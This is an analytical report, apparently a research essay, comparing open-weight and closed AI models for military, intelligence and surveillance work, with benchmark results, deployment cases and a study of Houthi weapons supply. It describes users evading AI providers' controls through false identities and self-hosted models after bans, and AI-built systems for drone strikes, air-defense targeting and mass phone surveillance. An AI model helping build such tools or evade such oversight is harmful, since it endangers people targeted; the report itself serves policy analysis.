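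The text test used a public collection of tweets from 2010. For each of 1,697 users, the models received one week of posts, with names removed, and estimated where the user lived. Kimi K3's median error was only about 6 km worse than that of the best Claude model, although it used the search tool for just 57 percent of users, compared with more than 99 percent for the Claude models. An error of 20 to 26 km usually means the right metropolitan area but the wrong neighborhood. For 135 users, or 8 percent, at least one of the six models tested came within a kilometer of the user's home, and most of those users had named a dormitory, a street or a local venue. Many of the users lived around New York, which is covered extensively in training data, so the results may not apply to a town in Shan State.

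In a third test, models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, and who in a group was worth investigating. Anthropic generated the posts for two fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Across 200 tasks, Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the best closed models when the evidence was easy or moderately hard to read, but fell behind when people had taken more care to hide. A typical task contained 37,000 words, which an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read, and Mythos Preview completed it in about 11 minutes.

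Most of these answers would help an intelligence service or a police force decide which few people, out of thousands, its analysts should look at, but nobody could aim a weapon with them. Anthropic did not test the harder military problem of locating a moving unit within minutes in a thinly populated area.

### Writing flight software

In the engineering tests, each model had to write control software for a simulated quadcopter, test it on a limited number of flights, and use the results to improve it. Wind and sensor noise varied from flight to flight, so a model could not succeed by memorizing one solution.

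The guidance test began when a pilot would hand control to the software, with the target vehicle already marked in the picture. Its nine settings ranged from a parked, brightly colored car in an open field to vehicles that were camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Each model made 540 launches. Kimi K3 hit the target on 1.6 percent of them, or about nine times, and nearly all of those hits were on the parked car. Opus 5 hit the parked car on 80 percent of launches and a car moving at road speed on 47 percent. None of the models could reliably hit the hardest targets.

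The 540 launches per model are weaker evidence than 540 independent trials would be, because they come from only 45 programming sessions of 12 launches each, and one good or bad program affects all the later launches in its session. The strike rate also includes early failures. If a program starts working on the ninth launch and never misses again, the session scores only 33 percent. The strike rate therefore measures both how quickly a model produces working software and how good the final software is.

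In the payload test, the drone had to find a target and drop simulated weights on it. Kimi K3 did well against a still target. Against a slow-moving one, it dropped the weights within five meters in about half its flights, which was clearly better than Sonnet 5. It almost never succeeded against a camouflaged, zigzagging car or in gusting wind. Even Opus 5 succeeded in only 28 percent of its flights in the wind.

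Kimi K3 flew competently by satellite navigation, but when the simulated enemy blocked or falsified the signal, it kept using the false position and ended up more than 100 meters off. Opus 5 detected the problem when the signal dropped out and came within five meters on about a third of flights. Every model failed most of the time when the false signal was subtle.

These results are less impressive when compared with what fighters already do. Kimi K3 did best at dropping things on stationary targets, which Myanmar's militias learned to do by hand in 2021. It did poorly at guidance without a pilot and at flying without satellite signals, the two tests that deal with jamming.

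### Planning and the laws of war

Tests from outside Anthropic offer some evidence that open-weight models are close to closed ones on written work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested mission analysis, in which a military staff works out its tasks, limits and risks before anyone proposes a plan. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gave 20 models the papers for ten fictional crises. Another AI model graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The grading model agreed with human planners about as well as they agreed with each other.

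A perfect brief would score 1. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.505. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest at 0.574. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so GLM-5.3 is level with Opus 5 and may not be far behind Muse Spark.

All the models left out a great deal. They met 58 percent of requirements when a document stated the answer but only 33 percent when they had to infer it, and about 60 percent of failures were omissions. Omissions are especially dangerous for a weaker side, because a headquarters that uses the model for lack of an experienced planner probably has nobody who can read a fluent brief and see what is missing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not collect briefs written by people, so nobody knows how a real staff would have scored.

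The benchmark also shows a practical drawback of closed models. A content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 in nine of its briefs, including every brief for one of the ten crises. On the remaining scenarios, the model did as well as Opus 5.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, and closed models consistently did better than open ones. Small models meant for field hardware recommended actions that broke the laws of war in nearly 70 percent of cases. Storing the models' parameters at 4 bits each also made them perform much worse.

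Tactical judgment fell most in difficult terrain and when one side was much stronger, as in most wars that a weaker side fights. The method may exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. Li and colleagues removed scenarios that models seemed to have memorized, but their more sensitive check works only on open models, so some scenarios that closed models remembered could have stayed in.

A small model can do better at military tasks if its developer trains it for them. According to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), US Army analysts used a three-billion-parameter open model to summarize documents on classified networks. It often did well but faltered on Army jargon, which led them to fine-tuning. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) claims in its title that a model small enough to run locally matches GPT-5 on military tasks. At 4 bits each,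 its 20 billion parameters would take up about 10 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. But the developer tested its own product, and GPT-5 is now well over a year old.

### Why the gap widens on long tasks

Open-weight models come close on reading and analysis and fall behind on engineering that has to work repeatedly. A likely reason is that errors accumulate. If a task has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

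**chance of finishing the task = *p*ⁿ**

Small differences in *p* have little effect on short tasks but a very large effect on long ones. An analyst can also use a report that is 90 percent right, but the same error rate in flight software may crash the drone.

Government tests of hacking show the same pattern. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though the second estimate is based on fewer tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. If all the steps were equally hard, Kimi K3 would need to succeed at each step about 93 percent of the time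 to finish one attempt in ten, compared with about 98.7 percent for a closed model that finishes 65 percent of its attempts.

Low reliability matters less when attempts are cheap and successes are easy to identify. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for a closed Claude model, so a patient user can afford many tries. Repeated attempts help with software that can be tested in simulation, but they help much less when every failure destroys a drone or alerts the enemy.

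The split between analysis and engineering has exceptions. According to Mantell and Stewart, when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own research, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Locating one photograph is also a short task compared with an analyst's full day of work, which involves many steps.

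Open-weight models are also getting better at long tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that both open-weight and closed models had improved and that the lag between them had stayed roughly the same. Anthropic's scores for Kimi K3 are therefore somewhat out of date, and open-weight models will probably reach Opus 5's level at flight software too.

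### What a model adds to a person's work

None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much better someone does a job with a model than without it. Measuring it would require giving the same job to similar people, some with the model and some without. The scores are good evidence about which model is better, but much weaker evidence that any model can replace an engineer or an analyst.

Anthropic's engineering scores may underestimate what a small team could achieve with these models. The models worked alone, without internet access, finished software to build on, or a person to study the test flights. Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling". A team could also buy a ready-made guidance module and avoid the tracking problem that most of the models failed to solve.

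Other features of the tests make the models look better than they would be in the field. A simulator has no faulty parts, and Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial social media posts were repetitive and unnatural. Models also cannot obtain explosives, motors or airframes. The Russian freelancers who used Claude to develop a drone swarm got as far as a simulated flight, so their case does not show how much further a model can help a small team get.

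The gap between open-weight and closed models matters less to a group that AI companies refuse to serve. In the joint British and American test, the evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers cannot do that. If the group does not use a mediocre open-weight model, its realistic alternatives may be to go without one or to use a closed model under a false identity until the company notices.

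### Weak and strong opponents

A lag of several months matters less when the opponent does little to make the task hard. An outpost without jammers or decoys will be about as difficult a target next year as it is today, so once an open-weight model can handle it, a better closed model adds little. In Anthropic's payload test, Kimi K3 would need about six flights to match five by Opus 5 against a still target, and about ten to match seven against a slow-moving one. Commercial drones are cheap enough that an attacker can make up the difference by using a few more.

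UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. Their simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-run military network.

An enemy of similar strength keeps changing the task. Ukraine's interceptor drones had the advantage for only a few months before Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones. An army whose software tools are six months behind could spend most of its time solving problems the enemy no longer poses. Kimi K3 failed in the conditions that a capable enemy creates, such as camouflage and false satellite signals.

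AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before the same abilities become freely available. A defense ministry can use those months to fix its networks and test new jammers, but a militia or a protest movement usually has neither the staff nor the money.

This lag weakens the case for open-weight models as equalizers. It hurts the weaker side in a war most, because that side usually faces an opponent with more jammers, more decoys and better access to closed models. A government that wants to identify protesters who post carelessly under several names has a much easier task, and Kimi K3 was already nearly as good as the best closed models at that.

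## Armed forces and security services that run open-weight models

Tests show what an open-weight model could do for an army or an intelligence service, but it is harder to find out which of them run one, because armies rarely discuss their software. Most of the public evidence consists of research papers, purchase notices and press releases. Papers and purchase notices can show that someone built, proposed or wanted to buy a system, but not that an officer relied on it.

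### Chinese papers, patents and tenders

ChatBIT, the best-known early case, was a research project. Researchers affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) built the model on Llama-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, and presented it in June 2024. They designed it for battlefield intelligence and operational decisions, according to *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications, but the company had no practical way to enforce them against people who already had the model. In November 2024, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies and defense contractors use Llama.

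ChatBIT is mainly of historical interest, because Chinese developers soon had better domestic models to build on. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, which draws on patent applications, judges that the PLA very likely uses both foreign models and Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba for intelligence work. The applications cover tasks such as writing reports from public sources and processing satellite images, but they don't prove that the systems they describe were built. In one from December 2024, a state-owned defense institute proposed training a military model on a combination of agents' reports, intercepted signals and imagery.

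Tenders are better evidence, since they show what the army is prepared to pay for. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a report for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to a story carried by BusinessWorld, but it could not verify all the documents in the Jamestown report. In a March 2025 notice, a military unit in Anhui Province sought a training range for hackers that would integrate DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

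The name "DeepSeek" on a tender does not indicate how capable the model is. Alongside its 671-billion-parameter R1 model, DeepSeek released "distilled" versions, which are much smaller models trained to imitate the large one. Most people who said they were running DeepSeek themselves were running a distilled version, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Some PLA units may be doing the same. Cheung and Lau also describe a continuing debate inside the PLA about how useful DeepSeek is.

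### American contracts

The US military wants open-weight models even though it has more ways to get AI than any other military, partly because they can run on computers with no outside connection. *EdgeRunner 20B*, a paper from the American defense contractor EdgeRunner AI, explains that an enemy can destroy a data center or the network that leads to it, and that security rules keep classified material off public networks. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records made from military documents.

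The paper describes a product and its test scores. In April 2026, EdgeRunner AI announced a Space Force contract in *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*. The contract is for office work, helping the Space Force buy equipment. The announcement does not prove that the Space Force uses gpt-oss, because EdgeRunner's platform can run many models.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. One is Nvidia, whose agreement centers on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot. Another is Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called open-source suppliers "a new effort" for the department, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not say when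 any of the models would be available.

Michael said that depending on one supplier had been irresponsible. The government had fallen out with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, which was already in use on classified networks. So even the richest military sees some value in a model that a company can't withdraw.

By 2024, US Army analysts were running a small open model on classified networks, an older and more modest example but better evidence of actual use.

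### Russia and Ukraine

The strongest evidence that a military has used an open-weight model against an opponent comes from hacking. APT28, a unit of Russian military intelligence, built malware that queried a language model during a break-in and ran the commands it returned. The model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to KCSI, an intelligence research center in London.

The hackers relied on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts open models, to run the model, and their malware reached it over the internet. The site could have cut them off. Losing access to a closed model might have stopped them, but because Qwen is open, they could have put the same file on another server. This is an example of substitute access, which means getting a comparable ability by another route when one supplier withholds it.

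KCSI takes the episode as a sign that sanctions have left Russia unable to build such models. That may explain why the hackers chose a Chinese model, but they seem more likely to have used somebody else's server for convenience or concealment than because they lacked chips. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

Ukraine's plans are more public, but they reveal less about military use. In late 2025 its digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for a national language model. This is an early step, well short of a military headquarters using the finished model. Small vision models that guide drones and search footage are still the best-documented military AI in Ukraine.

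### A surveillance platform in Mali

The fullest account of a poor state running local models comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a national surveillance platform. The customer was Mali's state intelligence service, ANSE. The platform targets all three of the country's mobile operators, which together have roughly 25 million SIM cards.

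The system's bottom layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The software above it can recognize a person's voice after a change of SIM card, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings from the data. It also checks people against the national biometric register. A language model writes an intelligence dossier for any phone number an officer enters.

Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses some of these records. The dossier component originally required a warrant, but this requirement was removed at the operator's request. In the new version, the control was off by default and the system kept data indefinitely. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted journalists, activists and opposition figures.

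Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the platform. The ban did not affect the platform, because ANSE had it on its own premises and it ran entirely on local models. Anthropic does not name these models, but they were almost certainly open-weight.

Anthropic could see the engineering work in detail, so its account is good evidence of what the consultant built but weaker evidence of how ANSE used it. The account does not connect the platform to any particular arrest. Governments could buy interception systems from specialist companies long before language models existed, but Mali's service probably gained a cheaper one that no foreign vendor could switch off and that automatically compiled dossiers that would otherwise have taken many analysts.

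The platform also depended on phone traffic, which can't be downloaded as the models can. ANSE had access to the traffic of three phone companies because it is part of the state. A rebel group with the same consultant and models would have had no traffic to run through them.

### Targeting software for Taiwan's air defenses

Anthropic's second case involves a much richer user. A researcher in China used Claude to write roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and suppressing air defenses, and produced 12 versions of the suite. Anthropic linked the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

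The suite starts with a map of an opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications. It calculates what each radar can detect and how well jamming would work against it. It then ranks the targets by value and vulnerability and assigns jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. The researcher included models of the American Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems. Partway through the project, the default scenario changed to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early warning radar, major air bases and batteries of Patriot and Taiwanese-made missiles.

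The researcher also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and gave it access to the suite's tools. An officer could then presumably ask for a strike plan in ordinary language without sending any questions outside that network. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the work, but again it could not block use of the self-hosted model. The description of the work does not show that the PLA adopted the software, and the accuracy of any jamming simulation is limited by its information about the radars.

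Much like the Russian drone-swarm freelancers, the Malian consultant and the Chinese researcher used a closed model for the programming and a local one in the finished system. If the closed model's developer detects such a project late, it can cut off only the programming help.

### What it costs to run a model

For a mid-sized model, the hardware is cheap. EdgeRunner's developers measured how fast gpt-oss-20b runs on ordinary equipment, counting in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model reads its input much faster than it writes, so

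**time per answer = tokens read ÷ reading speed + tokens written ÷ writing speed**

For their cost estimates, the developers assumed that a typical question has 10,890 tokens of input, including reference documents and earlier conversation, and 2,625 tokens of output, including the model's reasoning. The times below are based on these token counts and the speeds the developers measured.

| Hardware | Reading, tokens per second | Writing, tokens per second | Time per answer |
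|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 10,944 | 262 | 11 seconds |
| High-end laptop (MacBook Pro M4 Max) | 1,659 | 95 | 34 seconds |
| Light laptop (MacBook Air M3) | 365 | 23 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |

One gaming card could handle about 2,600 such questions in an eight-hour day. That is enough for a headquarters of 100 people asking 25 questions each, if the questions are spread through the day. The card slows somewhat on long inputs, so its actual capacity would be a little lower. A computer with such a card costs a few thousand dollars, so almost any armed group that can buy drones could afford one.

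By contrast, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026). This is somewhat more than the memory rule gives at 4 bits per parameter, because some parameters take 16. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialized parts, for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in fast memory. AMD ran the model on eight of its data center processors, each with 288 gibibytes of memory. The weights and the working data for one very long conversation took up about 71 percent of the processors' combined memory. AMD checked that K3 gave correct answers on this setup but made no claims about speed.

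Moonshot, K3's developer, recommends running it on at least 64 processors. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that 64 would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load. Eight processors at the same unit price would cost about $300,000, though AMD's large ones may well cost more. A group without a reliable power grid would need over 300 liters of diesel a day to run 64 processors, not counting cooling.

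Renting access to a model is far cheaper than buying the hardware to run it. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so $2.4 million would pay for 160 billion tokens, or about 60 million answers of the length in the example. Input charges would lower that number considerably, but few poor armies would come near even the lower number. The reason to buy the hardware is secrecy. For $2.4 million, a weaker side could instead buy 6,000 FPV drones at $400 each, which most commanders would probably prefer.

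### Engineers, data and networks

EdgeRunner's paper lists twenty authors. They did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs on a computer cluster, and three Army officers with over 45 years of combined experience checked most of the test questions. Some runs made the model much worse. When a training setting was ten times too high, the model's error rate on general military knowledge more than doubled. A small team could use the model without fine-tuning it, but the model would then know little about the war the team is fighting.

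The training data came from American military manuals, which are very numerous and written in good English. Other language models turned them into questions and answers, so labor costs were modest. A militia that has fought for four years may have very few manuals despite its experience. Its most useful material would be reports, maps and intercepted messages scattered across its members' phones.

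An analyst's AI assistant is only useful if it can search the unit's records, but collecting those records in one place creates a new risk, because an enemy who breaks into the network gets them all at once. The Pentagon has separate networks for different levels of secrecy and people to guard them. Shortages of electricity and computing power can also be obstacles, even in rich countries. They have slowed local governments' use of DeepSeek in much of China, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*.

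### Whether weaker sides gain

How much a force gains from an open-weight model depends on how much better that model is than the best alternative available to it. For the Pentagon, the gain is small. Its AI portal for unclassified work had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In August, the portal added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A force that suppliers of closed models refuse to serve might gain much more, and this is the best argument for calling open weights an equalizer.

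Patrick McSpadden, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, argues in Stars and Stripes that open models are instead a strategic advantage for the United States, because thousands of American companies, universities and military software teams can build on them. His opinion piece contains no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and matches what happened with drone guidance in Ukraine, where free software helped the side that could put it on more drones.

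So far, the documented cases do not support the claim that open-weight models are equalizers. China is much stronger than Taiwan, and Russia is stronger than Ukraine. Mali is one of the world's poorer countries, but its intelligence service used local models against people with far less power. In each case, the models may have brought the user closer to the capabilities of American intelligence agencies, but they may also have increased its advantage over its actual opponent.

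However, this record is biased toward wealthy militaries, because the PLA posts tenders on a procurement platform, American contractors advertise, and Anthropic can see only people who also use Claude. A rebel unit that translates intercepted messages with gpt-oss on a laptop would appear in none of these sources. Captured computers or interviews with fighters could reveal such uses, as interviews did for Myanmar's drone workshops.

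Showing that open-weight models help weaker militaries gain on their opponents would require a measure of results, such as how long a unit takes to get from an intercepted message to a strike, before and after it starts using a model, and the same figures for its opponent. A list of weaker militaries that use the models would not be enough, however long. No army has published such a comparison, although Ukraine already logs its drone hits by video and could probably produce its half.

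## Smuggled parts, free software and AI coding help in Yemen

Armed groups seldom leave a public record of the software they use, but one case from Yemen is fairly well documented. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a team in northern Yemen had used Claude to work on guided rockets and missiles. The Houthis, the armed movement that rules the north, could already strike passing ships, as well as cities more than 2,000 kilometers away. They gained these abilities with Iranian help and parts from ordinary trade, mostly before AI coding tools were good enough to make a difference.

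### From militia to missile force

The Houthis captured Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates soon went to war in support of the overthrown government. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, which draws on about 150 interviews and a database of some 140 seizures, describes the Houthis of 2014 as well organized but poorly equipped. Their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and antitank missiles. By October 2023 they had fired at least 1,000 rockets and missiles and carried out more than 350 drone attacks on rivals in Yemen and the Gulf. The cross-border attacks helped push Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to seek a way out of the war, and a truce began in 2022.

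The Houthis are poorer than the states they fight but richer than most armed groups. They collect taxes, control the telephone companies and claim 1.1 million fighters, though Western military observers think they could mobilize at most half that number. Myanmar's militias have far fewer resources, and some struggle to buy two drones in three months.

### Iranian designs and foreign parts

Iran and its allies first gave the Houthis advice and training. Advisers from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, began working with the Houthis around 2006, and Houthi fighters later trained in Lebanon and Iran. Dawn reported that UN experts also described technical help from pro-Iranian groups in Iraq and from the Quds Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

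The UN Security Council appoints a Panel of Experts to monitor its sanctions on Yemen. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) cites confidential sources who said that Hezbollah specialists were still in the country, advising on missile and drone operations. The Panel had no arms expert that year, so its findings on smuggling are stronger than its findings on the weapons.

Iran also supplies designs and kits. In June 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized 750 tons of munitions and equipment at sea. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone components from Red Sea seizures in 2024 and 2025. Those from the June shipment belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile, according to The Jerusalem Post. The weapons came in pieces, with codes matching each part to its system.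 AlTaher (2026) reports in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* that the labels used the missiles' Iranian names rather than their Houthi ones. This is good evidence that Iran's supply network packed the kits.

Yet only 5 percent of the 800 components came from Iran. The rest came from 16 other countries and territories, and manufacturers had made some of the electronics within the previous two years, so the buyers' supply routes were still working. The Shaheds that investigators examined in Ukraine had a similar mix. However, the 5 percent figure is a share of the number of parts, so a connector counts as much as a rocket motor. It also doesn't show who bought the parts, because an Iranian buyer can order a foreign chip and pack it into a kit for Yemen.

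The Houthis also buy parts, raw materials and machinery themselves, through a network that The Century Foundation says includes tribal smugglers in Yemen and businessmen in the export hubs of eastern China. These imports let them build some weapons at home, including long-range drones. UN experts found in an earlier investigation that the group obtained critical components from companies in Europe and Asia through chains of intermediaries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts Accuse Houthis of Violating Arms Embargo*.

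These shipments can look ordinary. One seized in November 2024 arrived in Aden from China with papers that listed 592 cartons of school supplies for about 50 companies. Inside the container, officials also found ten receivers for the tracking signals that merchant ships broadcast and five spectrum analyzers, which measure radio signals. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen also lists drone motors, control devices and satellite navigation units that smugglers regularly bring in through two land crossings from Oman. Omani officials told the Panel that they guard the border strictly and inspect what crosses it.

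A group with a working design can buy most of what it needs for a drone on the open market. Ballistic missile parts are harder to get, and the Century Foundation considers Iranian supply of some key systems and components critical. How the largest parts arrive is unclear. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but patrols have captured only five missile motors during the war, all in one shipment.

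### The Red Sea campaign

In November 2023 the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. Counts of the attacks differ widely. The White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025) gives 145 attacks on commercial vessels and 174 on US warships up to March 2025. The Century Foundation counts more than 115 "complex attacks" on commercial and naval ships up to October 2025, presumably treating several weapons fired together as one attack. The Houthis' leader claimed over 1,679 attacks by July 2025, a figure that probably includes those on Israel.

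In the first 14 months of these attacks, the Houthis targeted more than 100 merchant ships but sank only two and killed four sailors, according to NewsNation's *What to know as Yemen’s Houthi rebels launch new, more violent attacks*. They sank two more, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, in July 2025.

Drones were only one of the weapons used. The UN Panel describes attacks in which small boats carrying rockets and small arms approached a ship, one-way attack drones struck it, and anti-ship missiles followed. A group without a patron like Iran could copy the use of boats and drones, but it would have trouble getting the missiles.

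Even so, the effect on trade was large. About 60 percent of ships affiliated with the European Union went around Africa instead, according to the White House. The UN Panel, citing officials and shipping companies, says traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70 percent. The detour added about two weeks and 6,000 nautical miles to each voyage, and the average cost of shipping a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024. The Panel puts Egypt's loss of canal revenue at around $800 million a month. That looks too high, since a 70 percent fall from annual revenue of $10 billion would be about $580 million a month.

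Ships stayed away even after the attacks stopped. The Houthis hit their last ship of 2025 on September 29 and announced an end to the campaign in November. BIMCO's *Suez Canal transits still 60% down* (2026) reported that canal traffic in the first week of January 2026 was still 60 percent below the same week of 2023. A shipping company may choose the longer route even if it doesn't expect an attack on every voyage, so the threat the Houthis had made credible kept diverting ships at almost no further cost to them.

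### What the United States spent and lost

American and British aircraft and ships repeatedly struck Houthi launch sites, radars and weapons stores. In March 2025 the United States began a much larger campaign, Operation Rough Rider. The UN Panel reports more than 800 strikes in the campaign in one passage and more than 1,000 in another, while the Houthis counted over 1,712.

According to American estimates, the strikes caused a major drop in ballistic missile launches and a smaller one in drone attacks. Military experts from several countries told the Panel that the strikes had a limited effect on Houthi capabilities. Both accounts could be true, since a group may launch less while it is being bombed and recover afterward. Confidential sources said the loss of weapons stores hurt the Houthis most. The bombing also killed drone operators and assembly workers, but enough people who knew how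 to make the weapons survived.

The number of attacks and strikes is better documented than their cost, so these figures are rough estimates. If US warships fired two interceptors, costing about $2 million each, in each of the 174 attacks on them, the missiles cost around $700 million, not counting those used to protect merchant ships. The munitions for 1,000 strikes could have cost anything from tens of millions of dollars, if crews used only guided bombs, to $2 billion, if they used only cruise missiles.

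The Houthis claim to have shot down 22 American MQ-9 Reaper drones between October 2023 and April 22, 2025. At roughly $30 million each, the Reapers would have cost $660 million, enough to buy at least 13,000 Shaheds. But this comparison overstates what cheap drones achieved, because the Houthis presumably shot down the Reapers with surface-to-air missiles. It does show that an expensive drone can be a poor weapon against a group with even modest air defenses. According to the Century Foundation, the US Navy also lost two F-18 fighters when its ships maneuvered to avoid Houthi attacks.

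Oman brokered a ceasefire on May 6, 2025. The Americans and British stopped their strikes, and the Houthis stopped attacking American and British assets but did not promise to spare Israel or ships connected with it. Some US officials believe the Houthis gave in under pressure, whereas the Century Foundation says they arguably fought the United States to a standstill. The second view fits the terms better, since Washington obtained safety for its own ships, and two months later the Houthis sank two Greek-managed ships.

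The Houthis had much less success against Israel, which has some of the world's best missile defenses. Israel told the UN Panel that they fired 101 ballistic missiles at it between September 2024 and early July 2025. Israel intercepted 57, another 38 failed, and four struck, a success rate of about 4 percent. One of the four hit the grounds of Israel's main airport and halted air traffic. Forcing an opponent to keep defending itself is a military gain, but a much smaller one than being able to hit intended targets.

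### Iran and the Houthis in 2026

Iran used the same kind of weapon on a larger scale after the United States and Israel began bombing it on February 28, 2026. It fired an estimated 4,000 one-way attack drones before a ceasefire on April 8, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Nearly half came in the first week, according to Axios' figures. One drone killed six US service members in Kuwait. At $20,000 to $50,000 each, 4,000 drones would cost $80 million to $200 million, and the 10,000 Merops interceptors that the United States rushed to the region cost about $140 million. The Pentagon said during the war that drone attacks had fallen by 95 percent from their peak. Drones damaged radars, disrupted shipping and reduced gas exports in the Gulf, but they did not stop the bombing of Iran, whose opponents had almost complete control of its airspace. Iran also had its own drone industry,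 so it is a poor model for a militia.

The Houthis played a small part in that war, and some observers thought they were running out of supplies. In late March 2026, Yemeni government forces intercepted a ship from Iran carrying mainly copper wire and medicine. The Stimson Center concluded that a movement unable to import copper wire reliably could not sustain a missile campaign.

The Houthis were attacking ships and Saudi territory again by July. They may have had large stocks, or supplies may have come by unmonitored routes. One intercepted ship is weak evidence about other shipments. The Century Foundation had warned in February that Houthi and Iranian managers quickly move shipments to another route when one closes, and its view has held up better.

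The new fighting started in July, when someone bombed Sanaa's international airport to prevent an Iranian plane from landing. Yemen's government claimed responsibility, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict in Yemen and the Red Sea*, but the Houthis blamed Saudi Arabia and fired missiles and drones at Abha airport in the country's south, breaking the four-year truce. On July 20 they declared an embargo on Saudi shipping, then attacked at least four Saudi oil tankers. Oil reached $100 a barrel for the first time since May, and traffic through the Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, fell to its lowest level in months.

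These attacks were more valuable than those of 2023 because Iran was blockading the Strait of Hormuz and Saudi Arabia had moved much of its oil trade to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea. On August 24 a projectile struck a tanker 63 nautical miles west of Yanbu, and the Houthis said they had attacked a vessel in the area, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Attacked Vessel Offshore Saudi Arabia* (2026). Two weeks earlier, an attack in the Bab el-Mandeb had killed four sailors on a small cargo ship. Yemen's transport ministry blamed the Houthis, who did not claim responsibility.

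*Yemen’s Ansar Allah Offers Saudi Arabia Ceasefire Proposal Through Oman* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Houthis launched a ground offensive in September and captured the rest of Yemen's Red Sea coast. DeCamp writes for an American site that campaigns against US wars, but *US-Houthi talks focus on Red Sea shipping and Bab el-Mandeb* (2026), from the Israeli news outlet Ynet, also reports Houthi gains near the strait. Taking the coast required soldiers, as taking towns did in Myanmar, and in both countries long-range weapons did not keep enemy jets away. Saudi air strikes killed hundreds of civilians that fall, by DeCamp's account, but did not reverse the Houthi advance.

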